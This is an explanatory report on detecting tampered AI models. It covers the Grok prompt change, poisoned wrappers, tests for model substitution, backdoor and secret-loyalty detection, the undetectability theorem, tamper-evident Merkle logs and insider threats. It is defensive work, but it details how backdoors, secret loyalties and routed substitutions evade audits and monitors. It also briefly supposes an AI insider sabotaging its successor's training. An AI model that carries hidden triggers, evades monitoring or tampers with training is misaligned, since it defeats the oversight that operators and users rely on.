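Changing a model's system prompt can alter its behaviour as much as changing its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had modified the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process for prompt changes.

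A hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed the prompt change, but a hash of the live prompt would have differed from the approved one as soon as the change took effect. This check has to be separate from the review process, which someone had bypassed in this case. Many prompts contain details that change with each request, such as the date, so the operator should hash the template before the program fills them in.

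xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, adding checks on changes and setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publication lets outsiders examine the approved text, but they still have to trust that the running system uses it.

The files that come with a downloaded model carry a similar risk. A wrapper is the code that turns a user's request into the model's input and formats the answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built a wrapper that altered answers only when a hidden marker in its code and values in a settings file both passed a check. Someone who inspected either file alone would find it hard to see the wrapper's purpose. They tested this with 15 models and did not change any model's weights.

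Ordinary performance tests would probably miss the change. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. In the main experiment with five models, the change was visible in 91–100% of outputs, and in 75–82% when signatures covered the model but not the wrapper and settings. The unsigned files still ran, so the drop is not evidence that the signatures gave protection. Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to how answers were formatted, read and filtered.

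The experiment is limited because it made harmless additions to the answers, such as a banner. The attack also needed a secret key in the running system's configuration, which a real attacker would have to find a way to put there. But the basic weakness does not depend on this design, since any unsigned code that handles the answers can change them.

Signing the whole bundle prevents an outsider from changing these files unnoticed, but it does not help if the trusted signer wrote the malicious wrapper. Arif and colleagues also propose using a small program to check the wrapper each time it runs. The program compares the wrapper's hash with that of a trusted copy, blocks the wrapper if they differ, and records the result for later audits. It ignores spacing and comments, so changing them does not cause a false alarm.

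### Testing which model a provider serves

A customer who uses a model over the internet can test its answers for signs that the model was altered or swapped. The customer cannot hash the weights, and the model name returned with each answer does not prove which model produced it.

A customer can send the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare how often each answer occurs. Comparing single answers isn't enough because models choose words partly at random. For a question that the trusted copy answers "yes" half the time, the table shows how many answers the customer would need from each source to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

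| "Yes" answers from the provider's model | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|
| 70% | 90 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 52% | 9,800 |

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares whole answers, which makes its test more sensitive than counting a single word. The test measures whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source. In trials on commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, it detected differences between some services' answers and those of the published weights.

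Such a difference does not prove a swap, because the provider may have quantised the model, changed the prompt template or used different sampling settings. The test also needs a trusted copy for comparison. If the developer has never released the weights, the customer can only compare current answers with ones collected earlier. That could reveal a change, but it would not show whether the earlier model was genuine.

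A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by using the other model for only some requests. In the example above, a substitute that answers "yes" 70% of the time would be easy to detect with 90 answers. If it handled only one request in ten, the overall rate would be 52%, and the customer would need 9,800 answers. In their 2025 paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text performed poorly against this tactic and against quantised substitutes. They also considered providers that recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Mixing test prompts with normal traffic makes them harder to recognise.

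### Recomputing logged requests

A stronger test repeats the provider's calculation. This requires the weights, so a customer without them needs an auditor who has a trusted copy. The auditor runs a logged request and answer through that copy and checks whether it would have produced the same answer. This is quicker than generating the answer again, because the model can process all of the answer's tokens at once.

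In TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each answer. The auditor recalculates the activations and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. One version of DiFR (Karvonen et al., 2025) needs no fingerprint. The provider and auditor use the same random seed, so if the provider used the right model and settings, nearly all of the answer's tokens should match the ones the auditor's copy would have chosen.

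Rounding can make an honest provider's tokens differ from the auditor's, so the auditor must decide how many mismatches to tolerate. Suppose 1% of an honest provider's tokens differ, and 4% of a quantised model's do. A 300-token answer would contain about three mismatches from the honest provider and 12 from the quantised model. If the auditor raised an alarm at eight or more, about 1% of honest answers would trigger it and about 9% of quantised ones would not. With 1,000 tokens and an alarm at 22 or more mismatches, both error rates would be well below 1%.

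A smaller change could be nearly impossible to detect. If the altered model's mismatch rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the auditor would need about 63,000 tokens for an 80% chance of noticing. The auditor would also have to know the unaltered model's rate to within a fraction of 0.1 percentage points, and moving to another type of GPU could change the rate by more than that.

Recomputing logged requests can expose a swapped-in copy with a backdoor that test prompts miss. The copy may behave normally on every prompt a customer thinks of testing, but if a real user's request contains the trigger, its answer is likely to differ sharply from the genuine model's. An auditor who recomputes that request could find the mismatch without knowing the trigger, provided that the log still contains the request and the auditor's own copy is clean. If the auditor checks a random 1% of requests and attackers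 use the trigger only once, the audit has a 99% chance of missing it.

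## Can monitoring of a deployed model expose a hidden backdoor?

A backdoored model answers much as an untampered one would until its trigger appears, so an operator could learn almost nothing from its ordinary answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured this on models they had tampered with. On ordinary chats, the models' word probabilities differed from the original model's by less than 0.006 nats per token, where zero means identical. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts these probabilities, so a small shift would not point to a backdoor.

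Once someone sends the trigger, three kinds of record can capture evidence of it.

| Record | Evidence after the trigger appears | Why an operator may still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The trigger itself | It can be an ordinary phrase |
| Outputs and tool calls | The attacker's chosen behaviour | Insecure code or slanted advice can pass for an honest mistake |
| Activations | A change inside the model, sometimes before it answers | They take up too much space to store for every request |

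A trigger may take forms other than a single phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or a writing style, and others that need several triggers at once, which makes a user much less likely to set one off by accident. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that a trigger can also consist of short strings spread across a conversation. An operator who stores isolated requests could then have only part of the trigger, so the log should keep whole conversations together.

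### The odds of recording the trigger

Many operators store only a random sample of requests. If they log a share s of them, and attackers send k requests with the trigger, the chance of keeping at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Triggered requests | 1% of requests logged | 10% of requests logged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

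The formula applies when the system picks each request for logging independently. If it instead picks 1% of accounts and logs everything they send, an attacker who sends all 300 requests from one account has a 99% chance of leaving no record.

An operator can avoid these gaps by storing all the text, though this reduces users' privacy, but it cannot store all the activations. If it stores activations for one request in ten thousand, it has only a 3% chance of capturing a triggered request, even if there are 300 of them. If it instead runs a detector on the activations as the model runs, it can keep a score for every request. At four bytes each, the scores for 100 million requests would take up 400 MB.

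### False alarms at 100 million requests a day

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, and 10 of them contain the trigger. Its detector catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On an average day it produces

- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms
- 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If each alarm took a minute to check, the provider would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days to check them all. To reduce false alarms to ten a day, the detector would have to flag no more than one in 10 million clean requests.

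A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 a day, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two detectors that read the same activations would probably make some of the same mistakes. Reviewers could also group the alarms, because ten that share a strange phrase are more suspicious than ten unrelated ones.

The company in the running example has an easier task. If its model handles 100,000 requests a day, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms, which one person could check in under two hours.

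### Probes on activations

The best-known evidence that activations can reveal a backdoor comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper agents in 2024. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and sleeper agents are models that researchers have deliberately given a backdoor. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the researchers took pairs of short texts built around a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and found a direction in the activations that separated the two sides of each pair. They then measured how far the activations for a new request lay along that direction. They did not need to know the trigger or show the probe any examples of harmful behaviour.

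*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the result as an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered request scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about 17% of ordinary requests to catch 99% of triggered ones, which would be about 17 million false alarms a day for the large provider.

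According to the same analysis, the result might not carry over to other model families. Attackers can also train a model to defeat a monitor.

Later studies have found signals in newer models, though usually by starting with more information about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the researchers found those features using prompts they already knew contained the trigger. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not stop the backdoor.

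*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested probes for detecting malicious text planted in an AI agent's stored memory. On six recent open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3.6-35B, the probes that combined several layers had AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99. This is only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the planted text is in the model's input, whereas a backdoor is in its weights.

Whether a probe catches a backdoor also depends on what it is trained to detect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss the triggered request.

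Some detectors use only the model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, in under a second per answer. It leaves tests on 1,000 or more responses to future work, so these results come from a small sample. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, or 300,000 false alarms a day for the large provider.

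### Scanning the weights for a trigger

An operator who has the model's weights doesn't have to wait for an attacker to send the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft to extract it from the model. The scanner takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. It has four steps:

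1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs and joins overlapping ones together.
3. It breaks the strings into candidate triggers, puts each in front of a few simple questions and scores the effect. It keeps the ten best candidates.
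4. It tries those ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer,

averaged over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. It is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls if the trigger always leads to the same response. The usual answer also becomes less likely. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

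Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not on the list of candidates or ranked too low. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

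The scanner often does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, although other models were less sensitive. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It needs the weights, so it can't check a model that a customer reaches only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed triggers and did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner. The scanner's last step also needs a suitable measure of bad behaviour. For the fixed-phrase backdoor, they measured how similar the answers were, and for the code backdoor, they used a security checker. A backdoor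 that gave slanted advice would need a different measure.

The method also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their method takes a public model that they assume is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run other prompts through both models and look for those where the activations differ most.

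One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts close to the trigger can also score highly on the detection method, such as a plain statement about Hogwarts, the school in the books, so an investigator could work out the subject without guessing the exact trigger. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored on average between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 0.5 to 33 for near misses. When the researchers tried to hide a backdoor from the method, they also weakened the backdoor.

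The test prompts covered 518 subjects, including a few the researchers chose because they were close to the triggers. An operator could instead use its log of real requests, which might contain near misses that nobody would think to invent. The prompts used to train the copy should come from elsewhere, in case the log already contains the trigger.

The company in the running example should use either method before it fine-tunes the downloaded model. Its 70-billion-parameter model is five times the size of the largest model Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

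### Audits for covert loyalty

A tampered model might not have a fixed trigger or a fixed response. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is about models that covertly advance the interests of a person, company or state, called the principal. A model that always recommended one supplier's products would be a mild example.

Lamerton and Roger built three such models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged users to take extreme action that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of that kind. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behavior. When the researchers substituted another politician, the rate was at most 1%.

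They then audited the models at five levels, which differed in how much the auditors knew in advance. At every level, the auditors could only send prompts and read the answers (black-box access). They tried five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 30 answers per technique for each model.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
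|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both the politician and the condition | 40–50% in separate automated audits, with many false positives |

The figures for level 5 come from Petri, an automated auditing program that holds whole conversations with the model. They are hard to interpret because the original models, which had not been trained to be loyal, also gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest did so in 70% of audits. With less information, Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from the original ones.

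Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another language model to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation would give an investigator somewhere to start.

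Black-box audits do better against some other hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator tools for auditing 56 models with hidden behaviours. The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped. Models trained on examples of the hidden behaviour were harder to audit than those trained on documents describing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* (2025), writing the start of the model's answer was among the best ways to extract a secret fact, but it found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's three models. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying probes on those models next, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

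*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that although a trigger could be almost any string, only a limited number of people and organisations would plausibly tamper with a model for their own benefit. An auditor could list them and test each one, but with 50 candidates, 40 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 40,000 conversations.

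An operator could use its own logs to narrow down which person or company a backdoor might favor. It could take real requests that mention a suspected beneficiary, replace the name with that of a similar person or company, and compare the model's answers. Consistently better treatment for one name would justify a closer look, although a model can also pick up a bias from ordinary training data.

### What the undetectability theorem means in practice

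Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test before someone uses them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans, and the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

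They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)|

is negligibly small. In other words, no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing. They prove two main results, which rest on different assumptions.

The first method works on any classifier, but only if the tester cannot see inside it. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and only inputs with a valid signature trigger the backdoor. If nobody can forge the signatures, no feasible test can find even one input where the clean and backdoored models disagree. Someone who obtains a few inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't create a new one.

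The second result holds even if the tester has the weights and all the training data. It covers two simple types of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the normal training procedure on the real data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve two mathematical problems, one about lattices and the other about finding a faint pattern in random data.

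The theorem means that testing alone cannot certify a model from an untrusted trainer as clean. It does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has proved the second result for a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also doubt that an attacker could achieve the same secrecy through data poisoning. An operator can still record a triggered request when it arrives. If the operator has a trusted copy of the model, they can run the request on that copy and see that the answers differ.

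Better control over training could also prevent the second kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training and check that the trainer used them. Logging the random seed is not enough if the trainer could choose it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule of a backdoor planted through poisoned data, provided the rule enters the model only through the labels on the training examples. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and repeats the attacker's training procedure. This works because examples that are enough to teach the backdoored model which inputs contain the trigger are also enough to teach the defender's model. In experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, the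 defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective.

In the running example, Kaneko's result could help if the vendor's data was poisoned. It might not help with the downloaded weights, because the proof does not cover an attacker who writes a secret check directly into them. The company also needs to collect triggered examples. If the attacker used 250 and the company logs 1% of requests, its traffic would need to contain 25,000 triggered requests on average for it to collect as many, compared with 250 if it logged every request.

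### Searching old requests for a known trigger

Logs are far more useful once someone knows the trigger. That knowledge might come from a scan, a warning from the model's developer or a user who noticed a strange answer. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Working out the trigger from the bad behaviour is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

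An operator can easily search months of stored requests for a fixed string. Each match has a time, an account and the model's answer, so the operator can see who used the backdoor and what the model did. A search for the exact string may miss some uses, because partial triggers and even different words can set off the same backdoor.

A broader search finds more of these variants but also more innocent requests. The large provider would have 18 billion requests from the past 180 days. If a fragment of the trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, searching for it returns 18,000 innocent matches. The provider can rerun the matches through an isolated copy of the compromised model and keep those that produce the bad behaviour. It should therefore save the compromised weights when it takes the model out of service.

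Triggers based on a topic or writing style are harder to search for because the provider would need a classifier, which brings back the problem of false alarms. But the provider still has time to examine the results and knows what behaviour to look for.

A search that finds nothing is convincing only if the log is complete. If the provider kept 1% of requests and an attacker used the trigger 100 times, there is a 37% chance that none of those requests is in the log.

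## How can the records themselves be trusted?

When the company in the running example finds that its model file changed between two weekly checks, it will look in the storage log to see who wrote to the file. But that person may have used an administrator's account, which may also be able to edit the log. Records can fail in four ways.

| Failure | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes or deletes an entry later | An administrator removes the line that recorded the write | Hashes that link the entries, with the latest hash held elsewhere; write-once storage |
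| Nobody writes the entry | A job runs on a machine that has no logging program | Other systems' records of the same event |
| A compromised program writes a false entry | A malicious package logs the hash of the clean data while it trains the model on altered data | Logging from outside that program, backed by trusted hardware |
| The logging component is the way in | An attacker takes over the program that collects the logs | Few permissions, and a fixed version with a known hash |

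Logging programs are attractive targets because they run on many machines and process text that strangers can write. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. An attacker who got a certain string into a log could make the library download and run the attacker's code. The Trivy compromise also reached victims through a tool they had installed for security. A log collector should therefore be able to add entries to the central log but not read or delete them, and it should have no access to model weights or signing keys.

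### Linking the entries with hashes

Suppose the company's log has four entries:

1. The vendor's data arrives, with the hash a17c.
2. A filtering job turns a17c into 5be0.
3. A fine-tuning job turns 5be0 and the downloaded weights into 73f2.
4. The serving system loads 73f2.

The simplest way to protect them is a hash chain, in which each hash covers an entry and the hash before it:

```
c1 = H(entry 1)
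c2 = H(c1 + entry 2)
c3 = H(c2 + entry 3)
c4 = H(c3 + entry 4)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 2, then c2 changes, and so do c3 and c4. Anyone who wrote down c4 beforehand can recalculate the chain and see that the log has changed.

Checking one old entry in a long hash chain is inconvenient because the auditor needs every later entry to recompute the final hash. For a log of a billion entries, this could require about 32 GB of data, even if the chain used a 32-byte hash in place of each entry.

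A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. Sentry uses this structure to hash model weights. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four digits.

| Value | Calculated from | Original log | After someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Entry 1 | 3f0a | 3f0a |
| h2 | Entry 2 | 91c7 | **e25d** |
| h3 | Entry 3 | 7b18 | 7b18 |
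| h4 | Entry 4 | c0e4 | c0e4 |
| h12 | h1 and h2 | 5d92 | **08fb** |
| h34 | h3 and h4 | a6b1 | a6b1 |
| Root | h12 and h34 | 2e77 | **d41c** |

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log with the root 2e77, the company gives the auditor the entry, h1 and h34. The auditor hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result is 2e77, the entry belongs to the log. The auditor does not need to see entries 1, 3 or 4.

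This proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a billion entries (about 2³⁰) therefore needs 30 hashes, which total 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A similarly short proof can show that a longer log still contains every entry of an earlier version, in the same order. An auditor who saved Monday's root can check on Friday that nobody has rewritten Monday's entries, without downloading the log again.

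### Keeping the root outside the operator's control

An administrator who alters entry 2 can also recalculate the tree and replace the old root, 2e77, with d41c. The altered log would then pass every check the company could run. The change is detectable only if someone outside the administrator's control still has 2e77.

How often the company sends the root to an outside auditor also matters. If it does so each midnight, an administrator who tampers with a model at 09:00 has 15 hours to rewrite the log. Sending the root every minute would cut that to a minute at most, and a day's roots would take up only 46 KB.

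An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to customers. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this. Each one signs a new root only after checking that the new log extends the one it last signed. If customers accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator cannot maintain a second version without those witnesses' help.

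Certificate Transparency has applied this idea to the web for more than a decade. Browsers verify a website's identity using a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves a false certificate for Google's websites. Google engineers then designed public, append-only logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees. Major browsers now reject a new public certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it in their logs. An intruder can still obtain a false certificate, but must submit it to public logs for those browsers to accept it, and the website's owner can find it there.

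Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, keeps a similar log of signatures. Gan and Ghodsi explain that signers prove their identity through an existing online account, and that the log records both their identities and the signatures on their files. A model developer can check this log for signatures its staff didn't make, just as a website's owner can check for false certificates, but someone has to do this checking for either log to help.

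An AI developer would not want to publish its full training log, but it can publish just the root, which reveals nothing useful about the entries, and show individual entries to an auditor when necessary.

### Write-once storage and separate administrators

A Merkle tree can reveal that someone changed a log, but it can't restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original because programs can add records but not overwrite them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, along with keeping copies in several locations and requiring more than one person to authorise any change to a dataset.

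Some write-once systems are physical drives, but cloud providers also sell a software version that prevents a file from being deleted before a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's service, even the account's owner cannot shorten that period, although closing the account still deletes the files. The company should therefore keep its logs in an account that its training engineers do not administer, so that no one person can both tamper with a model and destroy the evidence.

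Each machine should also send its entries to that account as soon as it writes them. An intruder who takes over a training machine at 14:00 can falsify what it reports afterwards, but can't alter the entries it sent before then. Write-once storage doesn't prevent the later false entries, and it preserves them along with the true ones.

### Trusted hardware and Atlas

To trust a new entry, an auditor needs to know which program wrote it. A trusted execution environment can help. It is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's software. The processor hashes the software that starts inside and signs the hash. An auditor can then compare it with the hash of the approved program.

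Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built this into *Atlas*, a system for recording how a model was made. They work at Intel, and their prototype uses TDX, Intel's version of the technology, which isolates a whole virtual machine. They designed Atlas for developers who rent computing from a provider they do not fully trust. A provider's employee might poison the data, for example, or a model hub might supply a file with another model's signature.

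A program called the attestation client runs beside each job and handles its records as follows:

1. Before the job starts, the client hashes every input and asks a verification service whether the input is acceptable. It also checks the machine's hardware, firmware and software measurements.
2. While the job runs, the client records what the job does to its inputs.
3. At the end, the client hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the trusted environment.
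4. The signed record includes the hash of the attestation for each input, which links it to the previous job's record.
5. The client sends the record to an append-only Merkle log, built on Rekor, the log that Sigstore uses. The log accepts only records with valid signatures and measurements.

The contents vary by stage.

| Stage | What the attestation covers |
|---|---|
| Data processing | Hashes of the data before and after; changes to the dataset and the preprocessing steps |
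| Training | Hashes of the data, the starting model and the finished model; changes to weights, settings and configuration |
| Evaluation and deployment | Hashes of everything that goes in and comes out, with the same measurements of the machine |

Before the next job uses a model, the verification service checks the signatures and compares the model's hash with the expected value. It then checks that the recorded operations ran on an approved system. Finally, it follows the links back through earlier jobs, as far as the user's policy requires.

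The hardware makes it difficult for the provider's staff to interfere with a running job or read the data inside it, but it does not make the job's software trustworthy. As with a replay, the company in the running example needs a clean copy of the software to compare against. If the company approved an image that already contained the malicious Python package, Atlas would correctly attest that the approved image ran.

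Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. They exclude physical attacks, as well as side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. They also trust whoever runs the log and the verification service, so a developer that ran both would still need outside witnesses for the root. In the prototype, the verification service is part of the attestation client, so one compromised component could approve its own inputs.

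Atlas was tested on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted a version of the language model BERT, from pretrained weights to deployment. The other adapted BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel processors. Each training record for the reranker contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one. Atlas tracked the settings and progress for reranker versions based on two small language models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

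Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mainly because generating the records took time. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. They argue that Atlas would expose tampering, but report no attempt to attack it.

An 8% overhead would add almost five days to a 60-day run, but the figure may not hold at that scale. Large runs do most of their work on GPUs, where support for this kind of attestation was still weak, and Spoczynski and colleagues left coordinating trusted environments across many machines for future work. The company's short fine-tuning job is much closer to what they tested.

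### Entries that nobody wrote

Cryptography protects what a system has recorded, but it cannot show that the system recorded everything. If an engineer trains a model on a machine without Atlas, the log has no entry for that job, and its root is still valid. Numbering the entries would reveal a deleted entry, but not a job that was never logged.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a configuration mistake, rather than an attack, led to missing log entries at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Contractors who rated the models' answers used accounts with a flag meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of suspicious traffic. This lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and affected about 50,000 people.

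Anthropic could still investigate because it had another record, the raw transcripts. It used a Claude model to read every message people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

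The company could have found the gap much sooner by regularly sending a harmless request designed to set off the classifier and checking that it was logged. The test request would have had to go through a contractor's account, since the logging worked elsewhere.

The best protection for training jobs is to compare records that separate systems make of the same event. An insider at the company in the running example could secretly fine-tune the model to add a backdoor without recording the job in the training log.

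| Record | Trace of the secret job | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Eight GPUs in use for 12 hours, with no matching entry in the training log | A job started directly on a machine, outside the scheduler |
| Storage | A read of the original 140 GB model and a write of another 140 GB | Changes that stay in memory |
| Network | Large transfers between the storage system and the training machines | The content of encrypted traffic; work on one machine |

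The insider would have to falsify or avoid all three records to hide the job. That is difficult if different teams run the systems, but easy if one administrator's password opens all of them. Small changes are harder to catch than whole training jobs. For example, tripling the forum share in a data mixture involves editing only a few characters.

Most mismatches will have harmless causes, such as jobs that crash before writing their records, clocks that differ by a few seconds, and short jobs that engineers start to find a bug. The company could begin with mismatches that involve writing a file as large as a model, since there should be few of those. Older computing clusters may have less to compare, because Spoczynski and colleagues found that traditional job schedulers often cannot record events in enough detail.

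### Insiders who can override the controls

Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely. Employees risk prosecution, but they already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with the data, the training code and the weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. Requiring a second person's approval and keeping the logs under separate administrators would make it harder for an insider to act alone.

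These controls work less well against senior staff. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. A second approval gives little protection if the approver's job depends on the person asking for it. It would be better to report every override automatically to someone the executive cannot dismiss, such as an outside auditor, and to have an outside witness hold the log's root so that nobody could erase the entry later. An executive could still order a project to run on machines with no logging at all, and the evidence might then have to come from electricity use, purchase records or an employee who speaks up.

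An insider could also be an AI system. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor, since developers already use models to write code. This risk makes it more important to log each agent's identity. If an agent works under an engineer's account, an investigator cannot tell which of them made a change.

### Anthropic's plan for "eyes on everything"

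Anthropic plans to monitor its own development work for both human and AI insiders. The 19 October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". AI would then search these records for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. One stated purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of Anthropic's models. The October revision changed several other goals, but this one's wording and date are unchanged since the May version.

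Anthropic already had some of this monitoring. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. By October it was also signing all its internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models. The signatures had exposed one rare, harmless fault. A separate prototype checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, is to catch sophisticated attackers who modify a model after its training.

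Storing records in one place makes them easier to compare, but it gives an intruder a single place to attack. The systems that produce the records should keep their own copies, under their own administrators, so that someone can check the central records against them.

When an AI reviewer finds nothing, the data may be fine, or the reviewer may be unable to recognise a problem. Anthropic used to check samples of its later-stage training data against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat also found nothing. Planting known violations in the sample would help to show which was true here.

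### Checking the reviewers

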